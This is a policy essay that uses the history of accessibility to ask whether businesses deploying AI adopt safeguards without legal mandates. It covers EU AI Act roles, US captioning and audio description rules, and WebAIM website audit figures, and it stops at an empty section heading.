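# Will AI Deployers Adopt Safeguards Without Mandates? The Evidence from Accessibility

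## The question, and why accessibility is used as evidence

A few companies build large AI models, and far more businesses use those models in their own products, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot or a lender's screening software. Model builders often ship safeguards with their models. A safeguard is a feature or practice meant to prevent harm from an AI system, such as a content filter, a notice telling people that they are talking to a machine, an audit for bias or a protocol for users in crisis. The business using the model often decides whether to turn a safeguard on, how to configure it and whether to maintain it. The question is what these businesses do when nobody requires them to use safeguards.

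There is little direct evidence, because most businesses have used these models for only a few years and outsiders can rarely see how they have set them up. Digital accessibility, which means making digital products that people with disabilities can use, has a much longer record of a similar decision. For decades, television networks, website owners, app makers and public bodies have been able to offer features that help a minority of their audience. Some had no legal duty to provide them, some faced lawsuits, and others were under a mandate, meaning a legal duty to provide a specified feature or meet a specified standard.

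AI governance researchers often borrow evidence from older fields. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers drawing lessons for domestic AI safety rules from nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. Those precedents mostly suit the companies that build the most capable models, because there are few of them and a specialist regulator could watch each one. They are a poor fit for a deployer such as a dental practice with a chatbot on its booking page. Accessibility rules also apply to the dental practice, and anyone with a browser can check what it did in response.

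### Developers, deployers and the terms of EU law

A developer is a company that builds an AI model or a platform and ships features or safeguards with it. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's model or platform in its own product, service or decisions.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines "deployer" more narrowly, as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define "authority" as taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, which doesn't require technical control. A newspaper whose editors write with an AI tool is a deployer, but a company that commissions an advertisement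 is not if it has no say in whether the agency uses AI.

The Act's other main role is the provider, who develops an AI system or has one developed and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Many firms that the industry would call deployers are providers under this definition. Suppose a travel company licenses a language model, adds a chat window and a connection to its booking records, and offers the result to customers under its own brand. Under the Act, a model alone is not yet an AI system, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give a user interface as an example of a component that makes it one. The travel company added that interface, so it is the provider of the finished system even though it did not build the model. The Act calls a firm in this position a "downstream provider".

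Such a firm does not usually inherit the duties of the model's maker. Under the European Commission's interpretation in its *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) takes on those duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. A firm can also be both provider and deployer of the same system. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that when a firm outsources development, it is unclear how much control over the contractor's work makes the firm a provider.

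Duties under the Act depend on these labels. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page explains that since 2 August 2026 providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and deployers have had to label deepfakes, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company that supplies only the underlying model has no duty under that article, though the Commission's guidelines encourage it to build in measures that would help firms downstream. Most AI systems face no requirements under the Act, and an estimate made while the Commission was preparing its proposal put the share at 85%. So even in the jurisdiction with the most extensive AI law, an ordinary business usually has no specific duty. The everyday sense of "deployer" fits the question better than the statutory one, because the travel company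 and the newspaper both decide what to do with safeguards that somebody else built.

### The layers between a standard and a user

An accessible web page depends on several parties. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's technical standards, illustrates this in *Essential Components of Web Accessibility* with the example of alternative text. This is the written description attached to an image for screen readers, which are programs that read a page or app aloud or send it to a braille display. HTML, the language of web pages, provides a place for the description. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's standard for accessible websites and now also a benchmark in law, cover how to use it. Site-building tools can prompt for the text, browsers and screen readers deliver it, and somebody at the website has to write it.

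AI products have a comparable structure. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research group LawAI, divides the whole AI supply chain into seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and treats model developers and application deployers as separate stages even though one company may occupy both. Google, for instance, is a cloud provider, a data supplier, a model developer and an application deployer. The layers that matter for safeguards line up roughly like this:

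| Layer | Accessible website | AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | HTML and WCAG | Technical standards and codes of practice |
| Underlying platform | Browser or operating system | Model |
| Tool for building | Site-building tool | Application layer, such as a vendor's chatbot software |
| Business facing the user | Website owner | Deploying business |

The chatbot vendor Talkative illustrates the right-hand column. Its product runs on models from other companies, and its business customers configure the messages that the public sees, including any notice that an AI is answering. Talkative "strongly recommends" such a notice in every deployment, but the customer decides whether to include it.

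W3C also describes how support at one layer affects incentives at the others. When browsers and screen readers support a feature, users are more likely to ask for it and web developers are more likely to add it. More developers add it when site-building tools make it easy. If support is missing at one layer, people working at the others have little reason to add the feature, because users won't notice a difference. Low adoption among website owners can therefore have causes upstream. If an owner skips a feature that no browser supports, that isn't evidence of how businesses treat safeguards. The informative cases are those where every upstream layer supports the feature and the last business still has to act.

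### One unlabelled button

The final button on a shop's checkout page might be a small picture of a shopping cart with no text. Sighted customers recognise it, but a blind customer's screen reader announces only "button", as specification.website's *Empty links and buttons* describes for icon-only controls. After filling a basket and typing in an address, the blind customer cannot tell whether the button pays for the order or empties the basket.

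The repair takes a few words of code. The developer can put text inside the button or add an invisible label, such as "Pay now", with the aria-label attribute. HTML, browsers and screen readers already support these labels. The accessibility company Deque rates the fault "critical" in Deque University's *Buttons must have discernible text* and lists blind and deafblind people as those affected. The fault also affects people who operate a computer by voice, because the button has no name for them to say.

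Adding this one label would cost the shop almost nothing. The organisational work is harder, because someone must know that the problem exists, look for it on every page, and check again after each redesign. The return is also hard to see, because a customer who gives up at the checkout appears in the sales figures as just another abandoned basket. Disabled customers are a sizeable potential market. *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* (Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues) cites an official estimate that 28.7% of American adults, about 70 million people, have some type of disability. But any single feature serves a much smaller group, and most of those 70 million would have no trouble with a silent button.

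Much like the label, an AI notice in a chat window is a line of already supported text that the business can choose whether to include. Other AI safeguards are more burdensome. A bias audit needs data and outside expertise, and a strict content filter will block some legitimate requests and annoy paying customers.

### From accessibility to AI, step by step

The argument that connects the two fields has two premises and a conclusion.

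1. A business deciding on an AI safeguard has incentives similar to those of a business deciding on an accessibility feature. It bears the cost, the benefit goes mainly to a minority of users or to outsiders, and most customers do not notice when the feature is missing.
2. Under each legal regime, businesses either adopted accessibility features or did not, to an extent that auditors have been able to measure.
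3. Therefore AI deployers under the same regime will behave in much the same way.

This argument does not assume that businesses fail to act without a mandate. If networks or app makers widely adopted an accessibility feature without a legal requirement, the same reasoning would predict voluntary adoption of AI safeguards. The second premise can be checked against the record, and the evidence for it varies considerably by medium. The first is a judgement, and most of the dispute should be about it. For example, a company might fear a viral screenshot of its chatbot far more than a complaint about an inaccessible button.

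A more modest version of the conclusion is easier to defend. If website owners changed their practices when the law changed, AI deployers may well change theirs in the same direction under a similar legal change. This assumes that both groups respond to the same pressures, but not that they start from the same level of adoption. The share of websites with labelled buttons probably cannot predict the share of chatbots with crisis protocols.

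"The same regime" can mean that businesses have no duty at all, that the people they exclude can sue them under a general ban on discrimination, or that they are under a mandate. What businesses do is a separate question in each case.

American law shows how much the last two can differ. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) forbids businesses open to the public to discriminate against disabled customers. It carries a private right of action, so affected people can sue as well as regulators. Yet as Sommerfield and colleagues explain, the Department of Justice has never set a technical standard for business websites, so businesses must guess what would satisfy a court, and most that try aim for WCAG. For state and local governments, which Title II covers, the department issued a rule in 2024 that names a particular version and level of WCAG. If nobody enforces a mandate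 like this, it may change less than a private lawsuit would.

### How auditors measure accessibility

The second premise depends on audits, and the figures they produce are not interchangeable.

Most of the large numbers come from automated tests. Software loads a page and checks its code against a list of rules, so it can test millions of sites, but it detects only some failures. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility*, a 2025 study by a project that crawls 17 million websites a month, cites a British government comparison in which every popular tool caught fewer than half of the errors. Many WCAG criteria have no automated test, and some real barriers match no criterion at all. Deque's higher figure, "up to 80%" of issues, is a sales claim for its paid tool.

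The checkout button shows where the limit lies. In W3C's *Button has non-empty accessible name*, the published test rule for this fault, a button passes if its label contains anything. One of W3C's own passing examples has the label "My button". On a checkout page that would satisfy the scan and leave the blind customer exactly where she was, and W3C accordingly treats a pass as a sign that the criterion "needs further testing". Errors in the other direction are possible too, since browsers differ in how they handle some unusual code and a scan can flag a fault that certain users never meet. On the whole, though, a scan understates the problem. A site with detected failures very probably has real ones, while a clean result settles little, and the share of sites that pass is best read as an upper limit on the share that conform. (Conformance means meeting every applicable requirement of a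 standard at a stated level, usually WCAG's middle level, AA.)

An expert checking a site by hand can judge whether a label makes sense. Experts also catch faults that appear only in use, such as a keyboard trap, where someone navigating without a mouse enters a part of the page and cannot get out. This takes hours per site, so samples are small and the choice of pages matters. Experts also usually check against the standard, which can itself be wrong. In *Safe on Paper*, pawn002, writing as the maker of a colour-contrast tool that spread through American federal agencies, argues that WCAG's contrast formula passes colour combinations that people with low vision struggle to read, partly because it ignores the size and weight of the text. This is slightly unfair to WCAG, which sets a separate threshold for large text, but a page can still meet the standard and be hard for some people to read.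 pawn002 sees the same risk in AI, where a model can pass its safety benchmarks without being safe.

Self-reports include the conformance reports that software vendors fill in for buyers and the accessibility statements that public bodies publish. They can cover internal systems that outsiders can't scan, but the organisations writing them have an interest in a good result. They also go out of date quickly. Smashing Magazine's *Why Accessibility Is An Operational Capability, Not A Feature* (2026) makes this point about audits in general, describing a report as "now fiction" six months later, after dozens of releases and a redesigned menu.

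User tests come closest to measuring whether disabled people can use a website. Participants try to complete real tasks, such as buying something, and an observer records where they get stuck. But a handful of people cannot represent every disability or every combination of browser and screen reader, and a session that covers only the checkout will miss a fault in the returns form. Sommerfield and colleagues report that reputable consultants combine a scan, a review of the code and testing by disabled users. Almost nobody can afford to do that for thousands of organisations at once, so the widest surveys of the web rely on the scan alone.

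## Television captions and audio description: before, during and after mandates

Television is easier to audit than the web, because a programme either carries captions or doesn't, and anyone with a suitable set can check. It also allows a comparison between captions and audio description, because the same American networks had to decide about both. Captions show a programme's dialogue and sounds as text, for viewers who are deaf or hard of hearing. Audio description, which American regulators long called "video description", is a spoken narration of what is on screen, fitted into the pauses in the dialogue, for viewers who are blind or have low vision. Congress ordered captions in 1996. The rule on description took effect in April 2002, but a court struck it down that November, and it didn't return until 2012.

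Television makers were roughly comparable to AI developers, since they supplied equipment that other businesses relied on. The networks and local stations were the deployers.

### Captions without a mandate

In December 1976 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, permitted but did not require broadcasters to send captions along with the picture. According to an account published by the Senate HELP Committee, ABC, NBC and the public network PBS agreed a few years later to caption 16 to 20 hours of programmes a week, and the retailer Sears agreed to oversee the production and sale of decoders. CBS began captioning later. Viewers needed a decoder, which was a separate box, to see the captions.

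The decoder boxes went on sale in 1980, but by 1988 Americans had bought fewer than 200,000, according to Gallaudet University's *Closed Captioning Takes Firmer Ground*. The *Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990* put the number of deaf and hearing-impaired Americans at more than 24 million, or about 120 for every decoder sold.

A 1989 Department of Education survey looked into the reasons, and *The Stage Is Set*, a chapter of Karen Peltz Strauss's history *A New Civil Right*, describes the findings. Many deaf people did not know where to buy a decoder. Others objected to the price, still nearly $200 in 1990, of a device that worked with so few programmes. Hard-of-hearing viewers often preferred equipment that amplified the sound, and some wanted nothing to do with a product for disabled people. Installation was another obstacle. One seventy-year-old paid two servicemen a total of $98,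 but neither could work out how to connect the decoder to the television, video recorder and cable box.

Networks and deaf viewers each had little reason to pay for captioning until more of the other group did. Captioning an hour of television cost a network $1,000 to $2,000, but few homes had the decoder needed to see the captions, and only a fraction of those would be watching its channel. A decoder cost a viewer $200 and was useless for most daytime, cable and local programmes. According to Gallaudet's timeline, the networks' commitments wavered in the early 1980s as decoder sales grew slowly.

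By 1989 virtually every prime-time programme on the major networks had captions, and stations of all kinds together captioned about 390 hours a week, ten times the 1980 figure. No law required this captioning, although federal grants paid for a substantial part of it. Captioning was much rarer outside prime time. An estimated 90 of the country's 1,400 local stations, or about 6%, captioned their news.

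Cost explains much of the pattern. A couple of thousand dollars adds little to the budget of a prime-time drama but is a noticeable expense for a small station's nightly bulletin. In 1987 a deaf six-year-old, Amanda Montgomery, wrote to the presenter Fred Rogers asking for captions on *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*. The network turned her down for lack of funds, and the programme joined the captioning list sixteen months later, when the Department of Education agreed to pay.

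### The decoder chip

One solution was to build the decoder into the television. Americans bought about 20 million sets a year, so a requirement covering all of them could make captions available in 100 million homes in five years without anyone having to buy a separate decoder.

The FCC's chairman, Dennis Patrick, opposed the idea. In a 1988 letter to Senator Tom Harkin, who would sponsor the bill, he argued that "traditional marketplace efforts" were enough. Captioning had grown by 400% in five years, and private organisations were paying for 60% of it. A built-in decoder would raise the price of every television for a feature he thought relatively few people needed, and performance standards might hold back better technology. The Electronics Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body, called the proposal a regressive tax on the public. When supporters pointed out that captions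 also helped children learn to read, it replied that teaching reading was the schools' job.

Patrick's growth figures were accurate, but they measured captioned hours, which had risen from a low base without a matching rise in decoder sales. The association was right that most buyers would be paying for something they did not need. How much they would pay depended on the mandate itself, because the price would stay low only if nearly every set had the chip. EEG Enterprises, which was developing the chip, estimated a cost of about $5 a set in moderate quantities and $3 once production reached ten to twenty million. The National Captioning Institute, which supplied captions and decoders, expected the chip to add $10 to $15 to the retail price. Both amounts were small compared with the price of a separate decoder.

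For that reason, the association's fallback offer would have defeated the purpose. The association proposed exempting sets under 20 inches and requiring the chip in only one model for each larger screen size. Supporters estimated that this would have covered 40% of televisions, all of them expensive. Chips would have cost more, and the networks would have gained a much smaller audience.

Individual companies were less hostile than their trade association. When Frank Bowe, who had chaired a federal commission on deaf education, visited Japanese and Korean manufacturers in 1989, most told him that the chip was technically and economically feasible. A manager at Sanyo Fisher agreed to testify for the bill, then withdrew after the association contacted the company's president in Japan. Zenith testified in favour. It had invested millions of dollars in decoder technology and hoped to get ahead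 of its rivals.

Several network affiliates also backed the bill, which would enlarge their audience and require others to spend the money. But when deaf leaders considered asking for a captioning requirement in the Americans with Disabilities Act, television and film lobbyists fought it so hard that congressional aides warned it could stop the whole law from passing, and the advocates dropped the idea.

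President George H. W. Bush signed the Decoder Circuitry Act in October 1990. From July 1993, every television with a screen of 13 inches or more made in or imported into the United States had to be able to show captions. The threshold was a compromise between consumer groups, who wanted to exempt only sets of five inches or less, and manufacturers, who earned almost nothing on small sets. It still covered 96% of new televisions. Zenith had five models on sale by November 1991, well before the deadline. The trade association, which had opposed the mandate, started an advertising campaign that promoted captions as a way to learn to read, learn English and follow a game in a noisy room.

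A rule tied to a type of product can also fail to cover the product's successors. By 1995 people could watch television on a computer with a plug-in card. Cirrus Technologies built caption decoders into its cards, but many competitors did not. Cirrus's lawyers asked deaf advocates to help persuade the FCC to enforce the law against those competitors. The FCC decided that a computer sold together with a large enough monitor had to support captions, but that a card sold separately did not. Advocates appealed to the FCC in December 1995, and eleven years later it had not ruled.

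The history of decoders makes television harder to use as evidence about deployers. The networks were reluctant to caption in the 1980s partly because too few viewers had decoding equipment, a problem the networks could not fix by themselves. Congress required manufacturers to build decoders into televisions but left the networks free to choose whether to caption. In the Act, Congress found that a larger audience would "be an incentive to the television medium" to provide more captions.

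### The captioning duty and what it added

That incentive had little time to work. In February 1996, two and a half years after the chip requirement took effect, Congress passed the Telecommunications Act and told the FCC to write captioning rules. At 20 million sales a year, about 50 million sets that could display captions would have reached homes by then, compared with some 150 million televisions in use in 1990. We therefore don't know whether networks and stations would have captioned the rest of their schedules as the audience grew.

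The new duty required new programmes to be "fully accessible" through captions and owners to "maximize" the accessibility of older ones, with some exemptions. *Motion Picture Association of America v. Federal Communications Commission*, a 2002 court decision about audio description, quotes the relevant text. The FCC phased the requirement in, and from January 2006 it applied to practically all non-exempt new English-language programming.

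There are few before-and-after figures on a single scale. In September 2002, with more than three years of the phase-in left, Deborah Kendrick wrote in the American Foundation for the Blind's *What's on Tonight?* that it was rare to find a programme without captions on any network. TV Technology's *The Other Side to CC*, from the same decade, reported captions on much of cable and on local news, which voluntary captioning had mostly missed. These are impressions, not counts, but they describe a large change since 1989. The networks' prime-time programmes cannot account for it because they already had captions.

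At first the rules required captions but set no standard for their quality. A badly garbled transcript of a live broadcast could comply, much as a button labelled "My button" passes an automated accessibility test. In 2014 the FCC added quality standards, which require captions to match what the speakers say, keep time with them, run for the whole programme and avoid covering other important parts of the picture.

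The television rules did not cover Netflix's streaming service. The National Association of the Deaf sued the company in 2011 under the ADA's Title III ban on discrimination. In June 2012 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case, holding that Title III could apply to a business that operates only online. That October, in a consent decree (a settlement that a court can enforce), Netflix agreed to caption everything it streamed by the end of September 2014. By its own count, captioned titles already made up 90% of the hours its customers watched.

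Measuring by hours watched overstates how much of the catalog was captioned, because a few popular series can account for much of the viewing while thousands of obscure films have no captions. The decree mainly concerned the uncaptioned titles. Like the networks in 1989, Netflix had captioned its most popular material first, and it captioned the rest only under legal pressure. It is harder to judge how much of the 90% was voluntary. Netflix began captioning in 2010, before the lawsuit, but deaf customers were already complaining.

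### Audio description before the rule

Audio description is a better test than captions of what a deployer does when the equipment is already in place. Most televisions and video recorders built since 1990 could receive a second audio channel that could carry description, so viewers could switch it on without buying a separate $200 box.

ABC had sent Spanish commentary on *Monday Night Football* over this channel for a season, through affiliates in at least 33 markets, and Fox, NBC and CBS had also used it for Spanish. Yet the FCC's *Implementation of Video Description of Video Programming* (2000) found that some commercial broadcasters had the technical ability to offer description this way but none had done so. By contrast, the Boston public station WGBH had described more than 2,000 PBS programmes over ten years and more than 80 films for the cable channel Turner Classic Movies. Little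 if any description on cable existed without public funding.

Cost alone does not seem to explain the lack of audio description. WGBH charged about $4,000 to describe an hour of television, and the Narrative Television Network, a company founded by blind people, charged about $2,000. Even WGBH's price was less than 1% of what PBS spent making a drama or documentary. Networks also needed equipment for a permanent third audio channel, because stereo sound used two. Trade associations estimated that this would cost each network between $100,000 and more than $1 million. The FCC noted that public stations had upgraded for $5,000 to $25,000 each, and that the networks had already found a way to carry Spanish audio.

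Broadcasters also argued that the market for description was too small to justify even a minor expense, according to the American Council of the Blind's *Video Description*, a page written in support of the rule. Description does have a smaller audience than captions. Sports bars, gyms and people learning English use captions, but few sighted people want a narrator to describe what they can already see. Mary Watkins of WGBH later observed that captions' wider audience made it easier to find corporate sponsors for them. An hour of description also cost about twice as much as an hour of captions. If those differences are what mattered, voluntary adoption depends heavily on whether a feature is useful to people outside the group it was designed for.

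A milder version of the two-sided trap remained. According to Kendrick, many viewers had to turn on the second audio channel through an on-screen menu, which a blind person could not read. The option they needed was usually labelled "Spanish", and if a programme had both a Spanish soundtrack and a description, they got the Spanish. Demand for description was weak partly because its intended users could not easily turn it on.

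### Seven months in force

The FCC adopted its audio description rule in July 2000 by three votes to two, and the rule took effect in April 2002. In the 25 largest markets, stations affiliated with ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC had to describe 50 hours of prime-time or children's programmes every three months, which is about four hours a week. Larger cable and satellite companies had to provide the same amount on each of the top five cable networks. DWT's *D.C. Circuit Strikes Down FCC Video Description Rules* (2002), a law firm's note to clients, lists these as TNT, TBS, USA, Nickelodeon and Lifetime.

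Five months later Kendrick estimated that all channels together carried 30 to 40 described hours a week, depending on where a viewer lived. Nine networks meeting the quota exactly would have supplied about 35 hours, and PBS was contributing about 10 more, so her estimate suggests that a few networks were falling short. She also remarked that some had been faster than others. Even so, commercial broadcasters had changed rapidly. They had described nothing two years earlier, and now they described shows including *CSI*, *The Simpsons* and *JAG*.

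The Motion Picture Association of America sued, arguing that the FCC had no power to make the rule. The National Federation of the Blind also sued, because it thought the FCC had never established that blind people wanted description more than they wanted someone to read out on-screen text such as names, phone numbers and weather warnings.

On 8 November 2002 a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the film studios. Judge Harry Edwards wrote for the court that an agency can make binding rules only where Congress has given it the authority. The 1996 Act required the FCC to write regulations on captions but only a report on description. The House of Representatives had passed a version that would have let the FCC regulate description, but Congress left that provision out of the final law.

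That left the FCC relying on section 1 of the Communications Act of 1934, which directs it to make communication services available to everyone in the United States. Edwards held that this section covers the reach of transmissions, not their content. Rules about content raise free speech questions, so Congress has to authorise them clearly. The court considered description to be content because, unlike captions, which repeat existing words, it requires somebody to write a second script, choosing which details matter and sometimes settling what the director left ambiguous.

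Judge Karen Henderson agreed that the FCC lacked authority but disagreed about content, because she did not see why description had to be more than "spoken stage directions". Her view is somewhat convincing for an action scene but less so for a film whose plot depends on how two people look at each other. Edwards expressly gave no opinion on whether the rule was a good idea. Because the court decided the case on authority, it dismissed the Federation's petition as moot.

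### Ten years without a rule

The ruling created something close to an experiment, because it left the networks free to stop providing audio description after they had bought the equipment, hired the describers and built up an audience.

Watkins reported in the American Foundation for the Blind's *Please Describe What Just Happened* that several networks had cut back or stopped altogether. That article, from 2006, found that the overwhelming majority of programmes on the four big networks had no description. Nobody appears to have published a count of hours by network for these years. The FCC's order of 2000, the 2006 article and the FCC's *Video Description* (2011), which restored the rule, do allow a rough reconstruction for the broadcast networks:

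| Network | 2000, before the rule | April to November 2002, rule in force | 2006, no rule | 2011, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | None | 50 hours a quarter required | *The Wonderful World of Disney* | Not named as describing |
| CBS | None | 50 hours a quarter required | *CSI* | Some programmes |
| Fox | None | 50 hours a quarter required | *The Simpsons*, *Malcolm in the Middle*, *That '70s Show* | Some programmes |
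| NBC | None | 50 hours a quarter required | No current programme named | Not named as describing |

The 2006 entries are examples and may be incomplete. By 2011, three of the nine networks that the restored rule would cover were providing some audio description. The FCC named them as CBS, Fox and TNT. Eggerton, in *Copps Praises Fox, CBS, Others for Video Descriptions*, quotes FCC commissioner Michael Copps thanking those three, along with PBS and Turner Classic Movies, for continuing to provide description "on their own accord".

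The networks' motives for continuing are mostly guesswork. According to Watkins, those that continued picked their most popular shows and paid for the work themselves. Joel Snyder of the National Captioning Institute thought they might have been responding to good feedback from viewers. The FCC observed that continuing costs less than starting. Bills to bring the rule back, introduced by members of both houses of Congress, may also have influenced the networks, since one that expected a bill to pass had less to gain by dismantling its operation.

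Others depended on outside money. The Department of Education would pay for educational programmes but not entertainment, which helps explain why children's series did comparatively well. One supplier, WeSee TV, sold sponsorship inside the description. During the ABC police drama *Blind Justice*, the narrator mentioned a sponsor, GW Micro, when a pause was long enough.

CBS and Fox offered no audio description in 2000 but were still offering some in 2011, almost nine years after the rule requiring it lapsed. The seven-month requirement seems to have started the practice at those two networks, although the technology had been available for the previous decade. Most of the nine covered networks, however, stopped offering description before the rule returned.

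### The rule restored

In October 2010 Congress passed the Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act, which gave the FCC the explicit authority that the court had found it lacked. The restored rule became binding in July 2012 and applied the same 50-hour quota to the four broadcast networks and a new list of five cable networks.

Broadcasters met the quota for audio description but did not go far beyond it. In the FCC's *Video Description* (2014), a report to Congress, the National Association of Broadcasters said its members aired between the high 50s and 88 hours of described programming a quarter. It said part of the excess was a safety margin in case schedule changes left a station short. The cable industry gave no figures. Turner Classic Movies and PBS, which had no quota, continued to describe programs voluntarily.

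Even when a program had description, viewers did not always hear it. Stations and cable companies had to pass description through to viewers if their equipment allowed, but one Time Warner Cable customer told the FCC that he had left the second audio channel on for months without hearing any. The FCC often could not tell from such complaints whether a company had broken the rule, the rule did not apply, or the viewer could not find the right setting.

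In 2017 the FCC raised the audio description quota by 75%, the most the law allowed, to 87.5 hours a quarter starting in July 2018. A network could count each described hour twice, once for the first showing and once for a repeat, so the FCC's *Video Description* (2017) estimated the extra cost at about $315,000 a year for each network. That was about 0.01% of a broadcast network's programming costs and at most 0.08% of a cable network's. The Motion Picture Association of America, which had defeated the first rule, supported the increase, and the National Association of Broadcasters was the only commenter to oppose it.

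At least one network now provides far more description than the law requires. CBS's *Audio Description* page lists description for nearly its entire prime-time schedule in the 2025/26 season, all of its educational programmes and some live events, including the Grammy Awards. A broadcast network airs about 22 hours of prime time a week, so the quota of 87.5 hours a quarter is less than a third of its prime-time schedule. By its own account, CBS has provided description continuously since 2002, the year the first rule took effect. Its expansion beyond the quota came after a mandate had made description routine.

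It is harder to know how typical CBS is. TV Technology's *FCC Claims Substantial Growth in Video Description* reports the cable industry's statement that several networks were providing video description voluntarily, including some that were no longer required to because they had dropped off the FCC's top-five list. That would be a second case of description continuing after the requirement ended. But Next TV's *FCC to Hill* points out that the FCC had no numbers to support its claim to Congress of "significant progress".

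### Streaming services

The audio description quota applies only to television. In 2014, broadcasters and cable companies told the FCC that technical problems made it difficult to provide description online. The National Federation of the Blind replied that some suitable technology already existed. The FCC said it hoped the industry would take the initiative.

Netflix began offering audio description in 2015, starting with *Daredevil*, a series about a blind superhero that blind viewers had complained they could not follow. In 2016 it signed an agreement with the American Council of the Blind to extend the service. Amazon, Apple and Disney now also offer description on their streaming services. This is voluntary in that no quota requires it, but it happened after the captioning lawsuit had shown that a streaming company could face a claim under the ADA. Streaming companies could also use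 trained describers and established suppliers, whom broadcasters had been paying since 2012 because they were required to provide description.

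## Commercial websites: what annual audits have found

WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, has scanned the home pages of a million leading websites every year since 2019 for a survey called the WebAIM Million. Television has no such annual record because nobody published a yearly count of described programmes. About 44% of the pages in the survey's 2025 edition were on .com addresses. The rest include government, university and charity sites, so the totals cover more than business.

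### How the scan works

WebAIM takes its sample from published rankings of websites. It loads each home page, lets the scripts and styling run, and checks the result with WAVE, its own scanning tool. WebAIM (2025) defines an error as a fault that WAVE can detect, that notably affects users and that very probably breaches WCAG at Level A or AA. Each instance counts separately, so a page with thirty pale grey captions has thirty errors.

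These counts are low estimates. WebAIM (2019) estimated that software can detect around 25% of possible failures, and guessed that fewer than 1% of the home pages actually conformed. The scan also covers only home pages, which WebAIM chose because they are often a site's most visited pages and tend to get the most attention from its developers. It therefore misses problems elsewhere on the site, such as an unlabeled button at the checkout, and if developers take the most care with the home page, the other pages are probably worse.

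Changes in WebAIM's methods can affect the results from year to year. In 2024 WebAIM switched to the Tranco ranking, which leaves out many addresses that people never visit, such as image servers, and made WAVE's tests more comprehensive. WebAIM (2024) warned that these changes might account for part of that year's jump in errors.

### Eight years of results

| Year | Home pages with detected failures | Errors per page | Elements per page |
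|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% | 59.6 | 782 |
| 2020 | 98.1% | – | – |
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 | 887 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 | 955 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | 50.0 | 1,050 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 1,257 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 |

The share of home pages with a detected failure fell by less than two percentage points in seven years. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) suggests that a statistician would treat the 1.1-point rise in 2026 as normal variation. But with a million pages, random sampling error would be only a few hundredths of a point, so it cannot explain the rise. A change in the ranking or the scanner might. Either way, the audits show no sign of steady improvement.

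Home pages have also grown, with 84% more elements (page components such as headings, pictures and links) on average in 2026 than in 2019. Growth in the latest year was about 14%, measured against WebAIM's published figure for 2025. QualityLogic's *Accessibility Industry Update* (2026) gives the one-year growth as 22.5%, but that is the increase since 2024.

Because of this growth, the proportion of elements with a detected error halved, from one in 13 to one in 26, while the number of errors per page barely changed. WebAIM prefers the count per page because a developer can lower the proportion by adding invisible structural code without removing any barriers. The count per page is the right measure for a disabled visitor, but the falling proportion suggests that developers build the typical element somewhat better than they used to, and that larger pages have cancelled most of the benefit.

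The spread around the average had also been widening. In 2025 about a third of home pages had ten or fewer detected errors. Both that group and the number of pages with many errors had been growing.

QualityLogic suspects that AI-written code contributed to the rise in 2026, because models often produce inaccessible pages unless instructed otherwise. The evidence for this is weak. HTTP Archive thinks the owners of .ai sites very likely used AI to build them, yet its 2025 study, which used a different scanner, ranked those sites behind only .edu and .gov for accessibility.

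### Six simple faults

Six kinds of fault make up about 96% of the errors that WAVE detects, and they have been the same six throughout. The table shows the share of home pages with at least one instance of each. The 2026 figures come from Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*.

| Fault | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text too faint against its background | 85.3% | 79.1% | 83.9% | Change a colour value |
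| Image without alternative text | 68.0% | 55.5% | 53.1% | Write a short description |
| Form field without a label | 52.8% | 48.2% | 51.0% | Tie a label to the field in the code |
| Link without text | 58.1% | 45.4% | 46.3% | Add a few words |
| Button without text | 25.0% | 29.6% | 30.6% | Add a few words |
| Page language not stated | 33.1% | 15.8% | 13.5% | Add one attribute to the page's code |

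These repairs are not technically hard, although technical difficulty is a common explanation for low adoption of accessibility. Wissiak points out that the first version of WCAG covered missing alternative text in 1999. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, written after the 2026 results, argues that proven solutions are readily available and that organisations rank accessibility below other priorities.

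The 96% figure is not enough to support the argument on its own, because scanners are designed to find mostly simple faults. They largely miss keyboard traps and confusing checkout forms, which may be expensive to repair. But the scan shows that most owners have not fixed all the simple faults, so the difficulty of the other repairs is unlikely to be their main obstacle.

Site owners seem better at easy fixes they can make once than at easy fixes they have to keep making. Developers usually state a page's language once, in a template that every page shares, and the share of home pages without it has fallen by more than half. Alternative text has to be written for every new image, and the average home page went from 37 images in 2019 to 67 in 2026. The share of images with no alternative text fell from 33.6% to 18.5% between 2019 and 2025, but the share of pages with at least one such image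 has hardly changed since 2022.

Low-contrast text is an exception to that pattern. A developer can often correct a colour across a whole site with one edit, but low contrast is still the most common fault and accounts for about 60% of all detected errors. It probably persists because the people who chose pale grey text like how it looks.

Lack of skill explains some of the rest. ARIA is the set of code attributes that includes the invisible label from the checkout example. Developers use about six times as much of it as they did in 2019. Pages with ARIA averaged 59.1 errors in 2026, against 42 on pages without it. Much of that gap may exist because complicated pages use more ARIA. But WebAIM found in 2025 that 35% of menus built with ARIA created barriers because they lacked the necessary code and behaviour. One in ten "skip" links, which let keyboard users jump past a site's navigation,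 was broken. In these cases, developers tried to help disabled users but apparently never tested the result.

### Differences between sectors

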